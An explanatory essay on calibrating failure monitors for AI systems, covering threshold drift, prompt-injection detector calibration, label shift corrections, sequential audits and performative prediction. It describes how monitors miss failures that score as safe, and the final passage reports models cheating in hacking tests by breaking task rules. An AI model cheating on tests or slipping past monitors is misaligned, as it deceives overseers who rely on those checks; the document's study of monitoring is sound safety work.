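The agent test shows most clearly that the population had changed. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless cases, and it gave false alarms on 14 of 75 new harmless cases. If both sets had come from the same population, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than once in 500 trials. Access to the machine's internal state did not protect the probe from this change, though the text monitor did slightly worse.

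The text-similarity guardrail is a useful test of the sceptic's first step, because it measures an objective property of two texts. On the original cases, it flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from either model. It measured similarity just as well on the new cases, but whether similarity indicated harm depended on what users had asked for. At its standard threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flagged every reply that correctly quoted or reused an email at the user's request, and no ordinary acknowledgements. Xiao points out that the wording and the email formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

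Zero alarms in 192 replies was also weaker evidence than it would have been if the replies were independent, because they came from only 24 request templates with eight emails each. If replies from the same template tend to give the same result, they count for little more than 24 independent cases, and zero alarms in 24 cases rule out only rates above about 12 per cent. The 7.8 per cent for GPT-6 Luna could then be consistent with an unchanged rate, but the 35.9 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol could not.

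When a robot fails at a task, the failure itself is physical. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for models that control robot arms, built to give warning before the arm dropped an object or missed its target. The laws of mechanics are the same for every task, but the probes did much worse on tasks they had not been trained on. In simulation, a 0-to-100 measure of early detection fell from about 68 on familiar tasks to between 39 and 47 on new ones.

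Podolinsky and colleagues also chose thresholds with a finite-sample guarantee on both the maximum false-alarm rate and the minimum share of failures detected in time. The method set no threshold when the data could not support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, which the guarantee does not cover, the false-alarm limit was met in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs and the detection target in 57 to 90 per cent. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 7 to 10 runs. An older method that always sets a threshold met the false-alarm limit in at most 21 per cent of runs on new tasks.

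In all these tests, the type of indicator explains little about which thresholds held. Probe thresholds held in two of Gao's settings and failed in a third, and thresholds for both probes and text monitors failed when the tasks changed. Similarity between the old and new cases seems to matter much more. Frequencies often fail to carry over to new cases, as the sceptic says, but using an indicator closer to a physical state would not solve the problem.

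### A misleading measure of error on attacks

Some figures in the detector study make calibration look worse than it is. Biswas reports that the larger of two Meta detectors had an ordinary calibration error of 0.062 on one set of documents but an error of 0.907 "on the attacks alone". The second number is the average distance between the detector's score and 1 over the documents that contained a planted instruction.

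Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does badly by this measure. In the company's table, 165 of the 400 failures received a forecast of 55 per cent, 105 received 15 per cent, and the other 130 received 6 per cent or less. The average forecast for an actual failure is therefore

(165 × 0.55 + 105 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.005)/400 = 0.28.

The table's error "on failures alone" would be 0.72, even though each of its probabilities matches the observed frequency. Calibration compares a forecast with how often failure occurred among all the cases given that forecast, and selecting only the failures leaves out the rest of those cases. The error on failures mostly measures how far the forecasts for those cases fall below 1, which is a matter of discrimination.

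The ordinary error of 0.062 is not reassuring either. Only 60 of the 838 documents (7.2 per cent) contained a planted instruction, so forecasting 0 for every document would give an ordinary error of 0.072, and forecasting 7.2 per cent for every document would give 0. Biswas is right that a low pooled error can hide missed attacks, because expected calibration error does not measure how informative the forecasts are.

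Biswas also finds that when the detectors missed an attack, their confidence (1 minus the score) averaged 0.99 or more. This result follows largely from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. A miss is an attack that scores below the threshold, so the confidence for every miss had to be at least 0.97.

How well a detector ranks documents is more useful to an operator deciding what to do next. On planted instructions with openly harmful content, the larger Meta detector still had an AUROC of 0.89, so new counts of failures in each score bin could turn its scores into useful probabilities. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.44 on the same documents, slightly worse than guessing. Its failure rates would be about the same in every bin, so the operator would need a different indicator.

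### An attempt to derive a law

The physicists Johnson and Huo have tried to supply the law described as missing in step 4. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) develop a formula for the point at which a model's output turns from good to bad. Johnson and Huo first posted the formula in April 2025. They derive it from attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh earlier text when it produces the next piece.

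The formula uses three lists of numbers taken from the model's activations: **A** for the prompt, **B** for the average of some good phrases and **D** for the average of some bad ones. The dot product of two lists, written **A**·**B**, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is larger when the lists point in similar directions. In the simplified model, the context is a weighted average of everything written so far. The next piece of text is good if **B** has the larger dot product with the context, and bad if **D** does.

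If **A**·**D** is larger than **A**·**B**, the output is bad from the start. Otherwise it starts good. After *n* good pieces, the prompt has a weight proportional to e^(**A**·**B**) and each good piece a weight proportional to e^(**B**·**B**). The output turns bad once

*n* e^(**B**·**B**) (**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**) > e^(**A**·**B**) (**A**·**B** − **A**·**D**).

If **B**·**D** is larger than **B**·**B**, this happens at

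*n*\* = e^(**A**·**B** − **B**·**B**) × (**A**·**B** − **A**·**D**)/(**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**),

rounded up to a whole number. If **B**·**D** is smaller, the output stays good. For example, let **A**·**B** = 0.3, **A**·**D** = 0.1, **B**·**B** = 0.6 and **B**·**D** = 0.7. Then *n*\* is 0.74 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.48, so the output turns bad after two good pieces.

A real model has many layers, each with several attention operations and other steps that the formula leaves out. Johnson and Huo simulated one complete layer with 50 random settings and found that the change came after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the bare formula. The networks they tested stack many trained layers, so direct tests on those networks matter more than this simulation.

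In the first of these tests, Johnson and Huo asked six small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, three questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted whether the bad output would come at once or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting "at once" would have been right in 13. A method with that accuracy would get at least 16 right about one time in eleven, and the 18 cases are not independent, since they share three questions. After adding a seventh model, with 12 billion parameters, Johnson and Huo report 19 correct predictions out of 21. They compare this with coin-tossing, which is much easier to beat than always predicting "at once".

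The largest test used 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. As the theory predicts, a message was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier messages were undesirable, and the length of the conversation made no difference. This regression used message labels and no activations, so it tests a consequence of the theory rather than the formula. Other explanations would also fit the result. For example, if some conversations concern more dangerous topics, the share of undesirable messages so far would predict whether the next one is undesirable, even without a tipping mechanism.

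Estimating the probability of failure would require outcome frequencies even if the formula were correct. Someone has to choose the good and bad phrases for every subject, and may choose badly. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" have similar activations, and Johnson and Huo trace both disagreements between their automatic and sentence-by-sentence classifications to negation. The formula also gives a time or a yes-or-no answer, whereas deployed models usually choose words partly at random. Johnson and Huo note that prompts near the boundary, where **A**·**B** and **A**·**D** are almost equal, can produce either outcome. An operator who wants the probability of failure for such prompts could use the difference **A**·**D** − **A**·**B** as an indicator, group past cases by its value, and count the failures in each group. The probability would still come from these counts, but the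 theory would have provided a candidate for a better indicator, as physics does for rain.

### Beyond the record

Physical laws have an advantage over counting past outcomes because they apply to conditions that nobody has recorded. Weather forecasting now allows a direct comparison, since some AI models learn to forecast entirely from past weather, while numerical models solve physical equations.

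Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from an AI weather model's training data and then tested the model on Category 5 storms. It could not forecast them accurately. When they removed the strong storms of only one ocean region, the model could still forecast strong storms there to some extent, because it had learned from those in other regions.

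Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for real record-breaking weather in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The European weather centre's numerical model had smaller errors than several leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind, although AI models often do better on ordinary days. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more. Both studies tested model designs from 2022 and 2023, so newer designs may extrapolate better.

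For AI failures, the sceptic's objection therefore holds, but more narrowly. The company's table can estimate the risk of familiar failures in familiar uses, but not the risk in a kind of task that never appeared in the record, and no equations exist to calculate that risk. The methods for rare failures described earlier also extrapolate, but they rely on assumed curves rather than tested laws. An operator who opens the chatbot to a new use should treat the old table's estimates for that use as guesses until new counts exist.

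### Freezing the table

Any team with a table can find out whether it carries over to the next model version:

1. Before the new version runs, store the table, the bin edges, the definition of failure and the exact version of the monitor. Change none of them during the test.
2. Draw a random sample of the new version's responses in real use, or in a limited trial.
3. Have reviewers label them without seeing the scores.
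4. Count the failures in each bin and compare the rate with the frozen one.

Both rates contain chance variation. If a bin had *n*₁ responses in the old record and *n*₂ in the new sample, and *p* is the failure rate of both together, the difference has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Suppose the company labels 5,000 responses from a new version of its chatbot and gets these counts:

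| Monitor's score | New responses | Failures the table predicts | Failures found | Frozen rate | New rate | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3,400 | 17 | 51 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 900 | 18 | 24 | 2% | 2.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 400 | 24 | 27 | 6% | 6.8% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 30 | 29 | 15% | 14.5% | −0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55% | 50% | −0.9 |
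| All | 5,000 | 144 | 181 | | 3.6% | |

With five bins, a difference of more than about 2.6 standard errors in any bin is a reasonable warning sign, because chance alone would produce one in only about 5 per cent of such tests. Here the top four bins pass and the bottom one fails clearly. The new version's scores are lower, and the predicted failure rate from the table is 2.9 per cent, but the actual rate is 3.6 per cent. The additional failures are in responses that the monitor scored as safe. A team that looked only at the overall failure rate would think the new version an improvement, because that rate has fallen from 4 per cent.

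The change is confined to the lowest scores, which suggests that the new version fails in ways the monitor does not detect. If the odds of failure had risen by the same factor in every bin, the base rate might have changed instead, and a simple correction might be enough. Reviewers should read those 51 responses before anyone refits the table. Refitting would correct the probability for the bottom bin to 1.5 per cent but would not help the monitor detect the failures.

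The test needs many labels where failures are rare. If the team had labelled only 400 responses from the bottom bin, it would have expected 2 failures and found about 6. A count that high would occur by chance about once in 60 tests even if the table were exactly right. A pass covers only the uses in the sample and guarantees nothing about the next version.

Teams should keep the results of every such test, including the passes. After ten releases, a developer would have a record of how much the failure rate in each bin usually changes between versions, and could widen the intervals around the next version's probabilities accordingly.

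## Keeping the probabilities right when base rates change

The frozen-table test compares two versions of a chatbot, but failure rates can also change while the software stays the same. New customers may make riskier requests, or a trick for misusing the chatbot may spread on a forum. If the base rate rises from 4 to 12 per cent, the failure rate in the company's top bin could rise from 55 to 80 per cent or stay at 55, and the operator cannot tell which from the new base rate alone.

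### Three kinds of change

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of scores | The failure rate at each score |
| Label shift | The base rate | The spread of scores among failures, and among non-failures |
| Changed link | The failure rate at a given score, in a way that label shift does not explain | Nothing the operator can rely on |

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, but one week in January the model finds it in 5 per cent. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray, so the spread of scores stays the same among sick patients and among healthy ones. But a given score now implies a higher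 probability of pneumonia, just as a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month.

For the chatbot, label shift would occur if more people made the kinds of harmful requests that some users already make. Covariate shift would occur if users moved towards topics that get higher scores, but responses with a given score remained just as likely to be harmful. A new trick that produces harmful responses with low scores would change the link between scores and harm.

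Lipton and colleagues cite earlier work that matches label shift to cases where the outcome causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to cases where the observation causes the outcome. A monitor that reads finished responses is closer to the first case, because the harmful content is part of what produces the score. A probe that reads only the user's prompt is closer to the second. The direction of causation is a reason to expect one kind of shift, but not evidence that it has happened.

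Covariate shift also has to hold for the score itself, and it can fail there even when it holds for the inputs used to compute the score. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, simulated 6,000 cases in which the probability of the outcome alternated between 10 and 90 per cent as a single number *x* rose. This relation stayed fixed while the typical value of *x* drifted upwards. A model trained on the first 1,000 cases worked well at first, but by the last 500 its predictions were the opposite of the truth. A table of outcomes by score would have failed completely. The growing share of agent tasks in the company's top bin, described earlier, has a milder effect of the same kind.

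### Correcting the odds

Label shift has a simple correction. Let π be the old base rate and π′ the new one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure at score *s* in the old record are

P(*Y* = 1 | *s*)/P(*Y* = 0 | *s*) = [P(*s* | *Y* = 1)/P(*s* | *Y* = 0)] × π/(1 − π).

Label shift leaves the factor in square brackets unchanged, so only the base-rate odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

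Suppose the company's base rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent. The base-rate odds fall from 4/96 to 1/99, so the new odds are 0.242 times the old. The top bin's odds were 0.55/0.45 = 1.222, and multiplying by 0.242 gives 0.296, a probability of 22.9 per cent. The next table shows the same correction for every bin, along with the correction for a rise from 4 to 12 per cent, where the ratio is 3.27.

| Monitor's score | Old failure rate | If the base rate is 1% | If the base rate is 12% | Old share of responses | Share if the base rate is 12% |
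|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 1.6% | 60% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 20% | 19.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6% | 1.5% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15% | 4.1% | 36.6% | 7% | 8.6% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 55% | 22.9% | 80% | 3% | 6.2% |

An operator who blocks responses with a risk above 30 per cent would block none if the base rate is 1 per cent, those in the top bin if it is 4 per cent, and those in the top two bins if it is 12 per cent.

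The ratio is the same for every bin, so the correction adds the same constant to every bin's log-odds. An operator using a Platt curve can therefore keep the slope and change only the intercept. For the company's curve, the intercept *b* goes from −6.06 to −7.48 if the base rate falls to 1 per cent.

### The same traffic with two explanations

The last column of the table follows from label shift, in which failures and non-failures each keep their old distribution of scores but failures rise from 4 to 12 per cent of responses. An operator who sees the shares in that column among new, unlabelled responses might conclude that the base rate has tripled.

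Covariate shift could produce exactly the same shares. In that case each bin keeps its old failure rate, and the new base rate is

0.556 × 0.005 + 0.192 × 0.02 + 0.104 × 0.06 + 0.086 × 0.15 + 0.062 × 0.55 = 0.060.

The failure rate in the top bin is then still 55 per cent, not 80. The two explanations imply base rates that differ by a factor of two, but collecting more unlabelled responses cannot show which is right, because both predict the same scores.

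Labelling a few responses is usually enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. Among 40 randomly chosen responses from the top bin, the operator should expect 22 failures under covariate shift and 32 under label shift. A rule that picks label shift when there are 28 or more failures would be wrong about 4 per cent of the time, whichever of the two is true. If the count is close to 28, the operator should label more responses and consider that the actual shift may be somewhere between the two.

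### Estimating the new base rate without labels

If the operator has good reason to assume label shift, they can estimate the base rate from the scores of new responses alone. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) compares two ways to do this.

The older method counts how many new cases a classifier flags. Suppose the company's monitor flags scores of 0.6 and above. In the old record it flagged 270 of the 400 failures (67.5 per cent) and 730 of the 9,600 harmless responses (7.6 per cent). It now flags 14.8 per cent of all responses, so the estimated base rate is

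(0.1479 − 0.0760)/(0.6750 − 0.0760) = 0.12.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the monitor in place of the grading model. The monitor may be biased or uncalibrated, as long as it flags failures and non-failures at different rates. The method also works for more than two classes, and Lipton and colleagues prove how fast its error shrinks as the old and new samples grow.

Saerens and colleagues propose an iterative method:

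1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct the probability of every new case with the odds formula, using the current base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The result is the next estimate of the base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the company's new responses, the estimates are 6.0, 7.8, 9.2 and 10.2 per cent in the first four rounds, and they settle at 12.0 per cent after about a dozen. The first estimate is the covariate-shift answer, because the method has not yet corrected any probabilities. The rise from 6 to 12 per cent comes entirely from the label-shift assumption, so if the shift was actually a covariate shift, both methods will give a base rate twice the true one.

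The iterative method needs calibrated probabilities because, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains, it is maximum likelihood estimation with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities. Probabilities taken from a table of bin frequencies should be calibrated, but a monitor's raw scores often will not be.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data that satisfied the label-shift assumption. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of cases from two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When the true proportion of one class was 10 per cent, the iterative method estimated 14.7 per cent on average and the flag-counting method 18.1. At 90 per cent, the estimates were 85.6 and 80.9. Both methods gave estimates too close to the 50 per cent of the training data, probably because the network was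 overconfident and the researchers measured its error rates on its training cases. The estimates were still useful. At a true proportion of 10 per cent, correcting the probabilities raised the network's accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, and knowing the true proportion would have given 94.0.

Correcting the probabilities is harder when failures are rare. If the company's base rate fell to 1 per cent, the iterative method would estimate it from 10,000 new responses with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate for the top bin could lie anywhere from about 5 to 35 per cent. Labelling 500 randomly chosen responses would estimate the base rate about as precisely, without assuming anything about the kind of shift.

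Unlabelled responses can sometimes rule out label shift, because under label shift the failure rate alone determines the shares of all five bins. In the earlier test of a new chatbot version, 68 per cent of responses fell in the lowest bin. In the old record, only 62 per cent of harmless responses and 7.5 per cent of failures scored that low. No mixture of the two groups can reach 68 per cent, so label shift could not have been the whole explanation. A good fit does not prove label shift, because the shares in the 12 per cent example fit it perfectly but could also come from covariate shift.

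### Watching for change

The safest protection is to audit a random sample of responses regularly. Suppose reviewers label 100 responses a week, 20 from each bin. The operator can plot each bin's weekly failures on a control chart, with limits three standard deviations above and below the expected number. In the top bin, the expected number is 11 failures out of 20, so the limits are about 4.3 and 17.7. If the true failure rate jumps to 80 per cent, each week has a 21 per cent chance of producing the 18 or more failures needed for an alarm, so the alarm takes about five weeks on average.

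The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Repeatedly testing a running total would add a chance of a false alarm with every test. When each week's data are tested separately, a weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A sequential test avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets. It starts with a value of 1 and, after each label, multiplies the value by

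1 + λ(*y* − μ₀),

where *y* is the outcome, μ₀ is the normal failure rate and λ is a stake between 0 and 1. If the true rate is no higher than μ₀, the factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the value ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. For the top bin, with μ₀ = 0.55 and λ = 0.5, each failure multiplies the value by 1.225 and each harmless response by 0.725. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the value reaches 20 after about 30 labels on average, or a week and a half.

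A long quiet period makes the test slow to detect a change. After 300 labels at the normal rate, the value is typically around 0.00005 and would need about 130 labels at the new rate to reach 20. The usual remedy is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which adds up the logarithms of the factors and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The reset lets the test respond quickly, but Ville's guarantee no longer applies, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate.

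The test also depends heavily on μ₀. If the operator set it to 0.45 for the top bin, the value would grow by about 2 per cent per label even with nothing wrong, and an alarm would come after about 160 labels. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) report making this kind of error in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. They used the CUSUM form of the test to monitor a small reasoning model as it answered 100 school mathematics problems. After each token, a score between 0 and 1 combined the model's uncertainty with signs that it was repeating itself. They first set μ₀ to 0.15, although the average score in healthy answers was 0.23. The alarm went off in 93 to 95 per cent of answers and did not distinguish the bad ones at all.

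They then set μ₀ to 0.41, the level that 90 per cent of tokens in healthy answers stayed below. For the version of the model with 4-bit weights, 38 per cent of all answers were bad. The alarm caught 46 per cent of these, and 61 per cent of its alarms were correct. It still went off in about 20 per cent of good answers, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Ettifouri and colleagues blame both the reset and the strong dependence between successive scores, because the average score after certain passages of text can exceed μ₀ even when the answer is healthy. The study did not strictly separate the answers used to set the baseline from those used to test it, so the figures may overstate how well the method works.

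The study looked for problems within a single answer, not for drift over months of use. A random audit suits the test better than a single answer does, because its responses are drawn independently, whereas neighbouring tokens depend on one another. The operator still needs a good estimate of the normal rate, and the table's 55 per cent could be off by 6 points. Setting μ₀ to 0.61, the top of the interval, would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

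Rare failures are hard to monitor with any test. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in the lowest bin at the same false-alarm level takes at least 550 labels on average, even with the best allowed stake, λ = 1. At 20 labels a week, collecting them takes more than six months. If the operator is mainly worried about harmful responses with low scores, most of the audit should go to the lowest bin.

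### How far back to look

The operator can recompute the table from recent cases only, either routinely or after an alarm. A short window leaves few cases, and a long one includes cases from when the rate was different.

Suppose reviewers label *n* responses a week from a bin and its failure rate *p* drifts steadily by *d* a week. A window of *w* weeks has an average age of about *w*/2 weeks, so its estimate lags by *dw*/2. The mean squared error is then about

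(*dw*/2)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nw*),

which is smallest at *w* = (2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nd*²))^(1/3). For the top bin with 20 labels a week and a drift of 1 percentage point a week, the best window is 6.3 weeks.

| Window | Labels | Error from noise | Error from lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 40 | 7.9 points | 1 point | 7.9 points |
| 6 weeks | 120 | 4.5 points | 3 points | 5.4 points |
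| 12 weeks | 240 | 3.2 points | 6 points | 6.8 points |
| 26 weeks | 520 | 2.2 points | 13 points | 13.2 points |

If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 29 weeks. An operator rarely knows the drift in advance, but can try several window lengths on past data and keep the one whose forecasts had the best Brier score in the weeks after each window. A somewhat wrong length adds little error, as the rows for 6 and 12 weeks show.

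The operator can also use data from different periods for different parts of the table. If recent labels are consistent with label shift, the operator can estimate how scores are distributed among failures and non-failures from a long record, and the current base rate from a short, recent one. Recent labels from all five bins then help estimate one base rate instead of five separate failure rates.

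### Forecasts that are calibrated against any sequence

All these methods rely on assumptions about how the world changes. Researchers in statistics and game theory have studied what a forecaster can guarantee without such assumptions.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a forecaster whose daily probabilities of rain obey the rules of probability theory, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a set of days is selected by any rule that uses only information available beforehand, such as "days with a forecast near 30 per cent" or "days after rain". Dawid proved that if the set is infinite, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast on those days will match the frequency of rain in the long run.

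A forecaster's certainty of being well calibrated is no evidence that the forecasts are right. If 80 per cent of daily temperatures turned out higher than the forecaster's stated medians, the forecaster would still have to attribute this to chance. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory, since no sensible forecaster is so sure. Recalibration is incoherent under the theory, though it looks like common sense. The theorem is more useful to an operator as a source of tests. A forecaster who states the running frequency of rain every day is calibrated if that frequency settles down, but checking only the days after rain may show that the forecasts miss a pattern.

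*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no method that produces a definite forecast from past data is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In the proof, the true probability depends on the forecast. Whenever the forecast is 30 per cent, for example, the true probability of rain is 80 per cent, and every other forecast is wrong in a similar way.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who picks each forecast at random can be calibrated in the long run, to any desired precision, whatever the outcomes are. Each outcome may depend on the probabilities of the possible forecasts, but not on which forecast is drawn.

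A simplified example shows why randomising helps. Suppose a forecaster has stated 30 per cent on 100 days, of which 38 had rain, and 40 per cent on another 100, of which 36 had rain. The forecast of 30 was too low by 8 days, and the forecast of 40 was too high by 4. The squares of these errors sum to 80, and the forecaster wants to keep this sum from growing quickly. Stating 30 again would raise it by 11.7 if it rained, and stating 40 would raise it by 3.4 if it stayed dry. But if the forecaster states 30 with probability 1/3 and 40 with probability 2/3, the sum rises by less than 1 on average in either case. Rain increases the error at 30 and reduces the error at 40, and with these probabilities the two effects nearly cancel. Unless some forecast is already accurate, there is always a forecast that is too low just below one that is too high, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and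 a forecast of 100 can't be too low.

The guarantee is worth less than it seems because the forecaster in this example uses no knowledge of weather. Like the constant forecaster described earlier, it can be calibrated and still be useless. When Gupta and Ramdas ran a randomised method on historical rain data, its long-run forecast was just the average frequency of rain.

### Calibration without losing information

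Foster and Hart (2022) asked in *Calibeating* whether a forecaster can calibrate an existing set of forecasts without losing the information in them. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old ones' Brier score by the amount that miscalibration had added to it. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions with the same forecast. This is the company's table of bin frequencies, updated after every case.

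With *B* bins and *t* cases, the method's Brier score exceeds that of the best fixed table, chosen with hindsight, by at most *B*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if they are not independent or the population changes. For five bins and 10,000 cases, the bound is 0.0051. The company's table had a Brier score of 0.0289 on its own record, so an operator who had started with no table and built one up, updating it after every response, would have scored at most 0.0340. That is better than the 0.0384 of a constant forecast made with hindsight.

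But the comparison is with a fixed table. If the top bin fails 55 per cent of the time for half a year and 80 per cent for the next half, the best fixed forecast is 67.5 per cent, which is wrong by 12.5 points throughout. A method that only matches this forecast would do worse for most of the year than one that uses the failure rate from the most recent six weeks.

Gupta and Ramdas combine calibeating with online Platt scaling, which updates the Platt curve's two parameters after every outcome. Over any sequence of outcomes, the online curve's total log score is nearly as good as that of the best fixed Platt curve. They then sort the curve's forecasts into ten equal-width bins and replace each forecast with the past frequency of the outcome in its bin. In tests on four public data sets, reordered to create drift, this combination had the lowest calibration error. Refitting an ordinary Platt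 curve to all past cases every few hundred cases did almost as well as the online curve on this real data, but much worse in some simulations with stronger drift. A team that already refits its curve regularly may gain little from the online version. The bins would also need changing for rare failures, because most of the company's forecasts would fall in the lowest one.

A third version randomises within each bin and has a calibration guarantee for any sequence. Its expected calibration error is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√*T*) for bins of width ε and *T* cases. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 25 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 7 after a million. If the company always stated a probability of zero, it would be wrong by 4 points on average, which is below both bounds. The actual errors were much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee is too loose to be much use for rare failures.

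*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in online learning, where a forecaster tries to do nearly as well as the best constant forecast. A forecaster can therefore calibeat by running a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each value of the original forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper gives the first method that is calibrated and also calibeats at the best possible rate, with a total excess score that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. When the number of cases is large, the method's calibration guarantee is weaker than an earlier method's. The approach also works with several forecasters, so an operator with *N* monitors can do nearly as well as the best of them after recalibration, with an added excess score that grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

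*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether these guarantees depend on the Brier score. Calibration does not, because a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper score. This matters because every decision based on a forecast has its own proper score, which is the loss from acting as if the forecast were true. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by consistently treating one forecast as if it were another.

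The running bin average keeps its calibeating guarantee for scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but not for all bounded scores. The loss from a rule such as "block above 50 per cent" is not smooth, because it jumps at the threshold. Suppose failures and harmless responses alternate in a bin, starting with a failure. The running frequency is then above 50 per cent before every harmless response and exactly 50 per cent before every later failure. After the first case, the rule blocks every harmless response and lets every failure through, while blocking everything would be right half the time. Real outcomes will rarely alternate this exactly, but similar errors could occur in bins whose failure rate is close to a threshold. Foster and Hart show that the guarantee extends to all bounded scores if the method tracks every combination of the old forecast and the new one.

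### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

An operator's response to a failure forecast changes the outcome, whereas a rain forecast has no effect on whether it rains. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcome they predict.

Suppose the company sends every response with a forecast above 20 per cent to a reviewer, who corrects 90 per cent of the harmful ones before users see them. Of the 300 responses in the top bin, 165 were harmful, but only about 16 of those now reach users uncorrected. If the company refits the table on what users see, the forecast for the bin falls to 5.5 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the review stops and the failure rate returns to 55 per cent, until the next refit raises the forecast and the review starts again.

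No forecast for this bin can be calibrated, because a forecast above 20 per cent leads to a failure rate of 5.5 per cent and a lower one leads to a failure rate of 55 per cent. Oakes described the same problem, except that here the company's own rule, rather than nature, determines the failure rate in response to the forecast. Randomising the forecast does not help either, because Foster and Vohra's result requires that the outcome not depend on which forecast the forecaster draws, and here it does.

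Forecasting what would happen without a review avoids this problem, because the review does not affect that outcome. If failure is defined by the text alone, reviewers can label each response before correcting it. The table then stays at 55 per cent, and the forecast still justifies the review.

When a failure depends on later events, the operator has to let some cases proceed without intervention. The operator could release a random tenth of the top bin, 30 responses, without review and use their outcomes to estimate the untreated failure rate with a standard error of 9 percentage points. About 16 of the 30 would be harmful, which is acceptable only for minor failures. For serious failures, the operator can run the agent in the isolated copy of the system described earlier, where it can finish its task without doing damage.

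Random assignment also lets the operator measure the effect of review. In the top bin, the failure rate is 55 per cent without a review and 5.5 per cent with one, so each review prevents about half a failure on average. This comparison requires a separate table for each action, and the operator must record which action it took in each case and the probability of choosing it. If reviewers choose which cases to leave alone, they will tend to pick the ones that look safe, and the estimated failure rate without review will be too low.

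## Forecasting failure rates for a model not yet released

Suppose the company wants to replace its chatbot with a new model. All 10,000 cases in its record come from the old model, so the company has no failures of the new model to count. It can assume that the old failure rates will still hold, or it can have the new model answer stored conversations before release and count the failures.

### Carrying over the old rate

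In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an earlier model's failure rate would have been a good forecast in one case but not in another. The first case is cheating in hacking tests, where models sometimes broke the rules of the task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Using each model's rate to forecast the next model's would have given errors of less than 3 percentage points.

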